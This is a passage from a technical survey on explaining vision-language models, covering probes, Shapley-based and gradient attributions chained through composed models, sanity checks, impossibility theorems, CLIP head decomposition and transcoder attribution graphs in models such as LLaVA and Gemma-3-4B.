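VELens partly addresses this problem by reading visual tokens with the model's output layer. If it detects "yellow", that information is at least in a form that the model uses for words. However, attention heads read visual tokens through their own matrices, so they may not be able to use information that the output layer can read.

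The evidence may also appear too late for the model to use. In Qwen2.5-VL, VELens found that evidence for colours and objects rose sharply near the end of the network, leaving few layers to pass it on. The visual tokens' states after the last layer can't affect the answer because no attention step follows. VELens combines the scores from all layers, so its decision can draw on evidence that appears too late to affect the model's answer.

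The attention test gives some indication of how often the evidence is in a form the model can use. The test changed only how much attention the object received, so where it corrected a wrong answer, the existing heads could probably read the evidence. This happened in 25.2% of errors with detected evidence, but also in 12% of errors without it, which suggests that some of the corrections did not come from the evidence the probe found. For most errors counted as utilisation failures, it remains unknown whether the unmodified model could have used the evidence.

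Training the model on the task narrows the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on pairs of normal and edited images, which raised its accuracy on the questions they analysed from 11.6% to 65.2%. They then replaced progressively larger groups of the original model's language-model layers with the fine-tuned ones, and accuracy rose to the same 65.2%. The original encoder must therefore already have supplied enough information for these answers. Fine-tuning may have taught the later layers to read the count, or to expect unusual counts in edited pictures. In either case, the original layers did not use the information the encoder supplied.

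## Passing attributions through a series of models

To find how much each part of a photograph contributed to the score for "yellow", a researcher has to divide the score among the visual tokens, then divide each token's share among the values that produced the token, and so on back to the pixels.

### Dividing one score

A two-stage calculation is enough to compare the main methods:

u = x₁ + x₂

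y = max(0, u − 1)

Here x₁ and x₂ could be the amount of yellow in two patches, u a token that merges them, and y the score for "yellow". The input is (1, 2), which gives u = 3 and y = 2. The baseline, or reference input, is (0, 0), which gives y = 0. An attribution has to split the increase of 2 in y between x₁ and x₂.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To compute them, one adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each input changes the score. If x₁ comes first, y stays at 0 because x₁ alone does not exceed the threshold, and adding x₂ then raises y to 2. If x₂ comes first, it raises y to 1, and adding x₁ then raises y by another 1. The Shapley values are therefore (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for x₁ and (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 for x₂.

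For a set M of m inputs, let v(S) be the score when only the inputs in S are present. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ over S without i of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The fraction is the share of orders in which the inputs in S, and no others, come before i. The values add up to v(M) − v(∅), a property called efficiency or completeness. An exact calculation requires v(S) for every subset, and LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens have 2⁵⁷⁶ subsets, so practical methods sample or approximate.

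Integrated gradients, the method that Neo and colleagues applied to LLaVA-1.5, average the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, u reaches the threshold a third of the way along the line. The gradient is 0 before that point and 1 after it, so the integral is 2/3, and the attributions are 0.67 and 1.33.

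DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, compares only the two endpoints. Its rescale rule gives each nonlinear unit a multiplier, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Here the multiplier is 2/3 because y changed by 2 and u by 3. Multiplying it by each input's contribution to u gives 0.67 and 1.33 again. The two methods always agree for a single unit like this one, but they can differ in deeper networks.

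| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Rescale rule | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Multiplying the input by the gradient at the endpoint ignores the threshold, so those attributions add up to more than the score.

### The generalised rescale rule

Some composed systems contain parts, such as decision trees, that have no useful gradients. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extended the rescale rule to any series of models, provided that each model has an attribution method that satisfies efficiency. They called the method DeepSHAP and renamed it G-DeepSHAP in the version they published in 2022.

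Suppose that one model turns the inputs x into intermediate values z, and a second model turns z into the score y. The rule starts by attributing the change in y to the intermediate values, which gives each zⱼ a share ψⱼ. It divides this share by Δzⱼ, the difference between zⱼ and its value for the baseline input. The result is the credit for each unit of change in zⱼ. The rule then multiplies that by φᵢⱼ, the part of Δzⱼ that the first model's attribution assigns to input i, and adds up the products:

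credit(xᵢ) = Σⱼ φᵢⱼ · ψⱼ / Δzⱼ

In the example, the only intermediate value, u, receives the whole credit of 2. Since u changed by 3, each unit of change gets a credit of 2/3. x₁ contributed 1 unit of that change and x₂ contributed 2, so they get 0.67 and 1.33.

If the attributions for each model satisfy efficiency, so do those for the chain. The first model's attributions for zⱼ add up to Δzⱼ, which cancels the denominator, so the input credits add up to Σⱼ ψⱼ, the total change in y. In a longer series, the same step applies wherever one model feeds the next. The credits at each of these points add up to the same total, so a researcher can also stop partway and interpret, for example, the credits of the visual tokens.

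Attributions can sum to the correct total and still be divided incorrectly among the inputs. The chained rule gives x₁ a third of the credit because it contributed a third of u, although x₁ could not have raised the score alone. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biased relative to exact Shapley values. They describe the rescale rule as treating all inputs as one group, computing that group's value exactly and dividing it in proportion. The chained rule is exact if every model in the series is linear.

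The error can be larger when inputs cancel. Suppose that u = x₁ − x₂ and y = max(0, u), with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). The rule assigns zero credit when an intermediate value has not changed, and u is 0 at both the input and the baseline. So x₁ and x₂ each get 0, although their Shapley values are 0.5 and −0.5. Two patches with opposite effects on a visual token could likewise both receive zero credit.

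The result also depends on where we divide the system. If we treat the two stages of the first example as a single model and compute exact Shapley values, we get 0.5 and 1.5. If we treat them as two models, we get 0.67 and 1.33, although the function is the same. Chen and colleagues list this as an inherent limitation of the method, which does not guarantee "implementation invariance", the requirement that models computing the same function receive equal attributions. In LLaVA, a patch's credit could therefore depend on whether the researcher treats the encoder and connector as one part or two.

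### Absent inputs and baselines

Computing Shapley values requires the model's score with some inputs absent, but a vision encoder cannot run with a missing patch. One solution is to average the model's output over real examples that share the values of the inputs still present. This can credit inputs that the model ignores. For example, if a model recognises taxis only by their colour, this method may still credit their shape, because shape and colour occur together. Chen and colleagues instead fill the absent inputs with values from a baseline example. This shows more clearly which inputs the model uses, but it can produce unnatural inputs, such as a photograph with patches from another picture.

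Changing the baseline alone can change the attribution. In integrated gradients, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline. With an all-black image as the baseline, the black pixels of a black car get zero attribution, even if they are the reason the model answers "black".

Chen and colleagues demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a network that was 75.56% accurate. They chose pictures of a plane, a horse and an ostrich, all black. The dark pixels received little credit with an all-black baseline, but much more when the researchers averaged the attributions over 1,000 random training images as baselines. Integrated gradients and IME, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling, showed the same bias. This is good evidence that a black baseline hides dark objects, but weaker evidence that the averaged attributions are correct,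 since the researchers judged them mainly by whether they looked sensible.

Averaging attributions over many baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. For f(x) = max(0, x − 1) and an input of 3, baselines of 0 and 2 give attributions of 2 and 1, which average 1.5. The average baseline is 1, which gives an attribution of 2. An earlier version of DeepSHAP used the average baseline, which Chen and colleagues argue is wrong for nonlinear models.

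Changing the baseline can also change the question that the attributions answer. For a network that predicts whether a person will die within 15 years, the attributions for a 74-year-old man emphasised his age and sex when the baselines came from the general population. When the baselines were older men, the attributions gave no importance to sex and much more to physical activity. This second set also did better in a test that replaced important features, but Chen and colleagues used the average values of older men as replacements, which favoured that baseline.

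### Speed and ablation tests

To test the chained rule on different kinds of model, Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on handwritten digits, removed its output layer and fed its features into a set of decision trees. The trees detected zeros with 99.8% accuracy. They compared the rule with IME, KernelSHAP and LIME, which treat the whole system as a black box and run it on many altered inputs. The chained rule was about ten times faster than KernelSHAP, the fastest of the three. The speedup depends partly on the settings, because each black-box method used 100,000 samples.

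They then took the 10% of pixels with the highest positive attributions and replaced them with the average pixel values of the baseline images. If the attributions are good, this should lower the score sharply. They did the same for negative attributions, which should raise the score. Across 20 random draws of five images, the chained rule did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as IME. The bias does not seem to have hurt the results much here. But an ablation test only measures the effect of removing a group of pixels, not whether credit is divided correctly within the group.

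The last stage in the series can also be a loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction is. Chen and colleagues trained decision trees to predict mortality and then recorded people's weights in pounds instead of kilograms in part of the test data. Attributions of the prediction barely revealed the mistake, while attributions of the loss revealed it clearly only for people who had died. The model treated a higher weight as protective, so the inflated weights made its predictions for those people much worse. In a vision-language model, the same approach could trace a prediction error to the image patches that increased it.

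### Models with separate owners

The chained rule can be used when different organizations hold the models. Chen and colleagues simulated a bank that decides on home loans using its own data, a fraud score from one company and a credit score from another. Black-box methods would need access to all three models. With the chained rule, the bank computes how much each score contributed to its decision and sends the result to the company that supplied the score. That company divides the contribution among its own data and returns the resulting values to the bank, so nobody has to disclose a model.

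In this simulation, the bank's own attributions showed only that the two scores were important. The chained attributions showed that the fraud score relied heavily on how long ago the applicant had opened their oldest account, and the credit score on how recently they had missed a payment. When Chen and colleagues removed the five most important of the 22 features, the rule was competitive with the best black-box methods and ran several orders of magnitude faster. The companies were imaginary, though, and the "fraud" model was another model of repayment risk.

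The parties would have to agree on the baseline applicants. The rule divides by the change from each baseline, so the bank also has to send one credit value per baseline, or 100 values for each score and applicant in this test. The same exchange would be possible in principle if one company owned a vision encoder and connector and another owned the language model. But with LLaVA-1.5, they would have to exchange credit for the about 2.4 million numbers in the visual tokens, whereas the bank and each company exchange credit for only one score.

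### Obstacles in vision and language systems

None of these tests involved a language model. The formula does apply between LLaVA's connector and its language model, where both sides are continuous vectors, but the attention steps inside the language model need their own rules.

The chain of attributions breaks if one model passes text to another. Suppose a captioning model writes "a yellow car" and a language model answers a question from that caption. A tiny change to the image usually leaves the caption unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and a larger change may suddenly replace "yellow" with "gold". The difference between two words also has no obvious numerical value.

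In principle, credit can pass through the probabilities of the captions instead. If p(t | x) is the probability of caption t for image x, and s(t) is the answer's score given that caption, the average score is Σₜ p(t | x) s(t). Compared with a baseline image x′, caption t then accounts for

s(t) · [ p(t | x) − p(t | x′) ]

A researcher could attribute the change in each caption's probability to the pixels. This is practical if the captioning model chooses among eight colour words. If it writes full sentences, there are far too many possible captions to list, so the researcher would have to sample them.

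Sampling makes the attributions noisy. If a system answers correctly about half the time, measuring a difference in accuracy with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes about 800 independent answers each for the original and changed inputs. A Shapley value averages many such differences. Always choosing the most probable word removes this noise, but the attribution then describes a system that behaves differently from the one people use.

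Merged patches limit how precisely an attribution can locate its source. A chained rule can divide the credit of one of Qwen2.5-VL's visual tokens among its four patches, but it uses the same method that divided u's credit between x₁ and x₂, with the same risk of error. The encoder also mixes information between patches, so credit at a patch's position in the encoder's output may come from elsewhere in the picture. The credit of Idefics2's resampled tokens can't be tied to a location until it has passed back through the resampler and the encoder.

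A black image and a zeroed embedding are different baselines, because an encoder and connector turn a black image into 576 vectors that are generally not zero. Suppose u = x₁ + x₂ + 1 in the original example, so that a black image gives u = 1 and y = 0, while the input (1, 2) gives u = 4 and y = 3. With the black image as the baseline at both stages, u changes by 3, each unit of u gets a credit of 1, and the inputs get credits of 1 and 2. If the second stage instead uses u = 0 as its baseline, u changes by 4 and each unit gets a credit of 0.75. The inputs then get 0.75 and 1.5, which add up to 2.25, a quarter less than the score of 3.

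Using the black image throughout restores efficiency, but it may still be a poor baseline. A black image is still an image, and it may raise the score for the answer "black". Neo and colleagues' average visual token, which they used as a replacement when removing objects, is closer to the language model's normal input, but there may be no image that produces it. An attribution that used this token as its baseline could not continue to the pixels without a matching baseline image.

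### Whole models as players

Another approach treats each model as a player in a game and measures how well the system performs with different groups of models. In the Shapley formula, v(S) becomes the accuracy or other score of a system containing only the models in S. This method needs no gradients and works with text and sampled answers. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that work together, for example by debating or dividing questions among themselves.

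Exact values require running the system with all 2ⁿ groups of n models. Feng and colleagues instead measured the drop in performance when they removed one model from the full system, which takes only n + 1 evaluations:

contribution(i) = v(all models) − v(all models except i)

This "leave-one-out" value corresponds to one term of the Shapley formula, and Feng and colleagues report that it closely tracks the exact Shapley value. It can fail when models are redundant. If either of two models is enough to solve a task, removing one makes no difference, so both get a leave-one-out value of 0, although the Shapley value would credit each with half of the system's performance.

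Feng and colleagues studied five pools of three to eight models, using 12 collaboration methods and 12 datasets. They compared each model's contribution with its score when working alone. In 12 of the 15 combinations of pool and method type, they found no statistically significant relationship, and the other three correlations were at most 0.29. A model's score when working alone is therefore a poor predictor of its contribution in these systems. Noise may explain part of this result, because a contribution is the difference between two measured scores, and errors in either weaken the correlation.

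LLaVA cannot run without its encoder, connector or language model, unlike a debate, which can continue without one of its participants. If every incomplete system scores zero, each of the three parts gets a third of the credit, however good or bad it is.

Treating missing visual parts as the absence of an image gives a more meaningful game, but it may still reveal little. On spatial-relation questions, Chandhok and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 74.0%, while a language model without the image scored 25.6%, and chance was 25%. If we assume that the visual parts alone would score at chance, the Shapley values are 24.8 percentage points for the language model and 24.2 for the visual parts. The credit is almost equal because neither does much better than chance without the other. Comparing two encoders in the same system would better test whether the encoder limits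 the system's accuracy.

### Tests with randomised weights

An attribution can look convincing even if it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests to detect this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. In both cases, an attribution that depends on what the model has learned should change substantially.

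Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of an image network, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on its way back through the network, failed. Its maps of a bird barely changed as the researchers randomised more of the network, and resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The bird remained visible in the integrated gradients maps after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and the baseline. However, the signs of the attributions changed, and when the rank correlation with the original map included the signs, it fell to about zero almost at once. An object's outline in such a map is thus weak evidence that the model used the object. Rescale attributions may have the same problem, because they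 equal the input times the gradient in networks with ReLU units, no bias terms and a zero baseline.

For a composed model, a useful version of the test would randomise the language model and leave the encoder unchanged. If the attributions to the pixels stayed the same, they could not explain how the language model used the picture. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the weights of later layers do not affect many methods related to backpropagation, but do affect DeepLIFT.

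*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of these tests depend on the images and the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and produced clearly different maps for a random network. A method may therefore fail a test only because the original task made different models' maps look alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attributions, treats both tests as necessary but notes that a method can pass them and still be uninformative in practice.

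Researchers still use the weight test on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to HiT, an image classifier designed to show each patch's contribution. After randomisation, HiT's maps had low similarity to the originals, although the similarity was higher by one of the paper's two measures.

### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a feature's positive attribution is not reliable evidence that increasing the feature will raise the score, though people often assume it is. The result covers a large class of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values.

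An attribution that satisfies efficiency may not show whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the score. Suppose a model with one input has a score that rises from 0 to 3 as the input goes from 0 to 2, then falls to 2 as the input reaches 3. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, efficiency requires an attribution of +2. A second model, whose score rises steadily from 0 to 2 over the same range, gets the same attribution, but increasing the input slightly lowers the first model's score and raises the second's. The chained rule has the same weakness because it also satisfies efficiency.

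The general proof adds one more property, linearity. If a model's score is a sum of separate functions of each input, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ..., linearity means that the attribution of each input depends only on its own function. Together with efficiency, it gives

attribution of xⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baselines

One can therefore keep fⱼ the same near xⱼ and change it near the baselines to produce any attribution at all. Bilodeau and colleagues consider any rule that uses an attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as "rising" and "falling". Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates at which the rule correctly identifies each kind, in the worst case over all models. Then

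specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing. The theorem requires baselines outside the region of interest and a class of models flexible enough to include piecewise linear functions, and ordinary ReLU networks meet the second condition.

A worst-case theorem does not show that attributions fail for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict how the output changed when they moved one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they do not show whether attributions to larger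 regions or visual tokens would do equally badly.

The theorem also concerns how the score responds to small changes in the input, which a baseline attribution does not measure. An attribution of 2 correctly describes the difference between the score at the baseline and the score at the input. It may still help explain why a photograph of a yellow car scores higher than a blank image, but it is not a reliable guide to whether a slightly yellower car would score higher.

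Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering the second kind of question by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For models whose output cannot change too fast, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a 5% change in ten pixels can change the output by more than 1%. The test would give no false alarms and would detect over 90% of such effects. The number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is practical only for specific questions about a few pixels or regions.

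Grouping features is another possible remedy. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when features are correlated, attributions to individual features cannot represent some very simple functions, but attributions to groups can. In an image, a group might be all the patches that cover a car.

Correlated features cause further problems for attribution. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that even exact Shapley values can violate a consistency requirement when one feature duplicates information from another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, because many different models can fit data with correlated features about equally well, no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. It reports that the feature SHAP ranked most important changed in 68% of 77 public datasets. Neighbouring patches of a car door are also strongly correlated, so the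 ranking of individual patches within the door may do little to explain how the model recognised its colour.

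## Tracing a score back to heads, features and image patches

Attribution can be applied to a probe's score instead of the model's output. If a linear probe at layer 20 of a language model gives "yellow" a high score, an attribution can divide that score among the visual tokens, attention heads and feed-forward steps that produced the layer-20 state. The probe shows that the colour is readable at layer 20, and dividing its score shows which earlier parts made it readable.

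Tracing a probe's score is most useful when the probe and the model disagree. Suppose a probe predicts that a yellow car is yellow, but LLaVA-1.5 calls it white. Attributing the model's answer would explain the score for "white", but not how the probe could read yellow from the model's activations. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from text, in which a harassment report quotes a toxic message and the model continues with the harmless word "removed". Attributing that word does not explain how the model recognised the message as toxic.

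### Contributions along the probe direction

Because each layer adds to the hidden state h, h is a sum of contributions c₁ to cₙ, the first of which is the starting vector. If w and b are the weights and constant of a linear probe, the score is

s = w · h + b = w · c₁ + w · c₂ + ... + w · cₙ + b

Each product w · cₖ is one component's share of the score. The shares satisfy efficiency, meaning that they sum to the difference between the score and the baseline score, which is computed from an all-zero state. Computing the shares takes a single run of the model.

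Take a state of two numbers, with w = (1, −1) and b = 0.

| Component | Contribution | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Attention head | (0.5, 1) | −0.5 |
| Feed-forward step | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| Sum | (2, 1.5) | 0.5 |

The attention head added a longer vector than the feed-forward step but changed the score half as much, because most of its vector lies in a direction that does not affect the probe's output.

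These are only direct effects. The feed-forward step may have subtracted 1 because of what the attention head had just added, in which case the head is responsible for more than its −0.5. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) warns that a linear projection of this kind can't detect a head that affects the output only through later feed-forward steps.

Normalisation layers complicate the sum. Before most steps, a language model divides the hidden state by a measure of its size, such as the root mean square r of its numbers. A probe on the normalised state computes w · h / r, and r depends on all the contributions together. The usual solution is to hold r at its value from the actual run. In the example, r is 1.77, so the shares become 1.13, −0.28 and −0.57, which add up to the new score of 0.28. These shares no longer predict exactly how the score changes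 when a component is removed. Without the feed-forward step's contribution, r would be 1.90 and the score would rise by 0.50, not by the 0.57 that its share predicts.

A softmax causes a similar problem. *TPA* (2025) explains that although the outputs of attention heads add up in the hidden state, the probability changes computed separately for each head do not add up to the total change. Its method therefore divides logits among the heads, and a probe's score should likewise be taken before any softmax.

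### Heads and source tokens

An attention head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, so we can split its share of the score by position. For a colour probe, this would show how much a particular head contributed to the "yellow" score from the visual token covering the car's door.

Popovič and Färber (2026) did this for text in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. Their probes predicted the relation between two named things, such as a bridge and the river it crosses, from the state just before the model wrote the second name. The probes used the separate contributions of individual attention heads. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, they were 89.7% to 91.1% accurate in four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Probes on the full attention state, where the contributions are mixed, were 75.1% to 86.8% accurate.

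Popovič and Färber then added up each head's share of the probe's decision (HeadScore) and each source token's share (TokenScore). Across 16 relations, the probes were more precise for relations where a few heads accounted for most of the score. TokenScore was often highest on words that expressed the relation, such as "crosses", but sometimes also on words that only tend to occur with it, such as "bridge". Between 5.3% and 7.7% of the probes' errors were consistent with a strong reliance on such co-occurring words. They caution that these scores explain the probe's decision, not the model's computation. A probe can combine contributions that no later part of the model combines.

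### Concept activation vectors

An earlier method starts from a probe's direction and tests whether the model's output responds to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) called it testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

To define the concept "striped", a user collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their states at one layer of an image network. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups and points towards the striped side. For an image x with layer state f(x), the sensitivity of the score for "zebra" is its slope in that direction:

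S(x) = ∇(zebra score at f(x)) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive. Even a meaningless set of photographs produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They kept a concept only if its TCAV scores differed significantly from 0.5.

In two widely used image classifiers, the method linked stripes to zebras, red to fire engines and Siberian huskies to dogsleds. The vectors could also expose associations in the example images. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes.

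TCAV counts only the sign of the slope, so a concept with a positive effect on every zebra image scores 1, whether that effect is tiny or large. It also measures the slope at a single point, so it doesn't divide the score among the network's parts. But it does test whether the output is sensitive to the probe's direction, which tracing the probe's score backwards does not.

### Heads and patches in CLIP

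CLIP is well suited to the linear method because a caption can serve as the probe. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) builds on the fact that CLIP forms its image vector at one extra position, the class token. Attention heads add information from the patches to this position. The final vector is therefore a sum of many small vectors, one for each combination of layer, head and patch, plus the starting vector and the feed-forward contributions. The dot product of a small vector with the vector for "a yellow car" measures how much that patch, through that head, raised or lowered the match with the caption.

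Replacing a layer's direct contribution with its average over many images tests how much that contribution matters. Doing this for all the feed-forward steps lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, by only 1 to 3 percentage points in three CLIP models. Nearly all of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers. The earlier layers still matter because the late heads use what those layers compute.

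Gandelsman and colleagues then searched for text describing each late head's output. Their algorithm, TextSpan, starts from a large pool of descriptions written by ChatGPT. It picks the description that accounts for the most variation in the head's output, removes that description's direction and repeats the search. Some heads clearly specialised in shapes, colours, counts or places. The top descriptions for one shape head were "a semicircular arch", "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval".

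Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird. Using these labels to choose which heads to remove, namely those associated with that cue, raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of photographs from 48% to 73%. The patch contributions also outlined objects better than earlier methods that used CLIP without extra training.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024), by the same three researchers, examines the effects that one layer has through another, which the original decomposition leaves out. Another gap remains for composed models. LLaVA receives CLIP's patch vectors from an earlier layer, not the final vector of the class token, so a head's speciality at the class token may not describe what it contributes to LLaVA's visual tokens.

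### Relevance passed through attention

Models with separate image and text parts need a way to follow influence from one to the other. Chefer and colleagues (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, keep a table R of how relevant each token is to every other token. At the start, each token is relevant only to itself, and there is no relevance between image and text. Each attention layer then updates the table. For attention within one sequence, the rule is

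Ā = average over heads of max(0, gradient × attention weight)

R ← R + Ā · R

The gradient measures how the output score changes with the attention weight, so heads with more influence on this answer contribute more. Suppose the word "car" already has a relevance of 0.4 from one patch, and the entry in Ā for attention from the answer's position to "car" is 0.5. The answer then gains 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of relevance from that patch. Similar rules cover attention between image and text.

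According to the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), the method explained self-attention better than several earlier approaches. But it discards negative values, so it can't show evidence against an answer, and its relevance values may not add up to the answer's score. It also builds its maps from the attention layers and ignores the feed-forward steps, where much of a model's computation happens.

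### Attribution graphs and transcoders

A feed-forward step is hard to trace because it is nonlinear and each of its internal units may respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder replaces it with a much wider layer in which only a few units, called features, are active at a time. With x as the input to the step, the transcoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

and training makes this output match that of the original step. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the hidden state. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reconstructs a state from that same state, so it does not connect a step's input to its output.

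The transcoders are then used to build a substitute model for one particular input. The substitute replaces each feed-forward step with the transcoder plus a saved error term, which makes up the difference from the original output. It keeps the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) points out that these replacements don't change the model's output on that input. But they make the substitute linear in the active features, so one can calculate how much each feature affects a later one.

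Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, give the strength of the edge from feature s to feature t as

A(s → t) = aₛ · (dₛᵀ J eₜ)

Here aₛ is the activation of feature s, dₛ is its decoder vector, and eₜ is the encoder vector of feature t. The matrix J describes how a change in the hidden state at s reaches t through the residual stream and through attention heads whose attention weights are held fixed. If aₛ = 3, dₛ = (1, 0), eₜ = (0.5, 2) and the change arrives unaltered, the edge is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the change arrives only through a head that passes on a fifth of the vector, the edge is 0.3.

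This repeats the linear case at every feature, with eₜ in place of the probe's weights. The incoming edges, including those from the error terms and the input vectors, add up to the feature's input apart from a constant. (The features must also stay active. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses transcoders that keep the 1,024 highest values, so its edges hold only while a feature remains among them.)

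A complete graph is too large to read. Yang and colleagues kept enough of the most influential nodes to cover 80% of the total influence, and enough of the most influential edges to cover 98%. People then looked at the images and texts that activated each remaining feature most strongly, gave the feature a label and merged features with similar functions. The edge between two merged groups is the sum of the edges between their members.

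### A probe score at the end of the graph

An attribution graph normally ends at the score for the model's next word. Palit and colleagues instead ended it at a linear probe's score for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning or truthfulness. For each prompt, they built both kinds of graph, then removed either the features unique to one graph or those shared by both. The table gives the results for two concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a text-only model.

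| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next word's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the model can lose most of the probe's signal and still produce the same word. Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing an output rely on separable mechanisms. But for truthfulness, the features shared by the probe's graph and the next word's graph mattered most, and in Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the probe's graph left the probe's score almost unchanged. Part of the separation may also be automatic, since if the graphs for the next word include features in layers after the probe, removing those features cannot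 affect the probe's score.

The graphs also helped identify what the probes had learned. Two features in the first layer, which responded to derogatory language and to expletives and slurs, carried most of the predictive signal for the toxicity probe. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases but was almost equally active on positive and negative prompts, so it probably detected the type of text. An informative feature for truthfulness responded to place names, which are common in false statements such as the claim that Berlin is the capital of France. An accurate probe may therefore depend on words that happen to accompany the concept in its dataset.

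The same method could trace the score of a colour probe in a vision-language model. For a photograph where the model answered "white", it would show which features and visual tokens supported the probe's "yellow" score, but not whether the model used them.

### Circuits in Gemma-3-4B

Yang and colleagues applied attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4B, a vision-language model. Its encoder divides an image into 4,096 patches and pools them into 256 visual tokens, which enter a 34-layer language model. They trained one transcoder per layer on text, captioned photographs and questions about images, with up to 48 active features in each transcoder.

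The early-layer features that Yang and colleagues inspected mostly responded to either images or text. Features that combined an object's appearance with its meaning appeared from about layer 20. One such feature represented both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. In the layers below it, features for planets activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither. Appearance and meaning may combine earlier for simple properties, because an image of an unfinished sum activated features for numerals in the lower layers. These findings rest on features that people labelled by hand, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of manual work makes the method difficult to evaluate quantitatively.

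They also traced a well-known mistake, in which the model answered "5" when asked to count the fingers on a six-fingered hand. The score for "6" was no higher than the scores for unrelated digits. In the graph, the visual tokens activated a feature that combines the appearance of a hand with the number five, and this feature led directly to the answer "5". The researchers found no feature for six or for six objects, although other images had activated features for groups of three. They suggest that the encoder may not represent the sixth finger strongly enough, or that the language model may not use that information.

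The graph can't distinguish between these explanations. A feature for six might be missing because the visual tokens don't contain the count, because the transcoder never learned such a feature, or because pruning removed it. A probe trained to predict the number of fingers from the visual tokens would help narrow this down. If it succeeded, the encoder could not be the only cause.

Labelling features for images takes a lot of processor time. Building a graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one H100 processor, but finding the inputs that activated about 1,000 features in a graph took 20 hours of processor time. A text feature can often be understood from one word and its context. For a visual token, the researchers used maps of where the encoder attended, which sometimes failed to mark the relevant region. Thirty extra photographs of sea otters made one graph much easier to interpret.

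### Transcoders and sparse autoencoders on Flickr30K

*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders in the same Gemma model. Both had 40,960 features per layer, with up to 64 active at a time. They reproduced the feed-forward outputs about equally well, with the transcoders leaving 4.9% of the variance unexplained on average and the autoencoders 4.8%.

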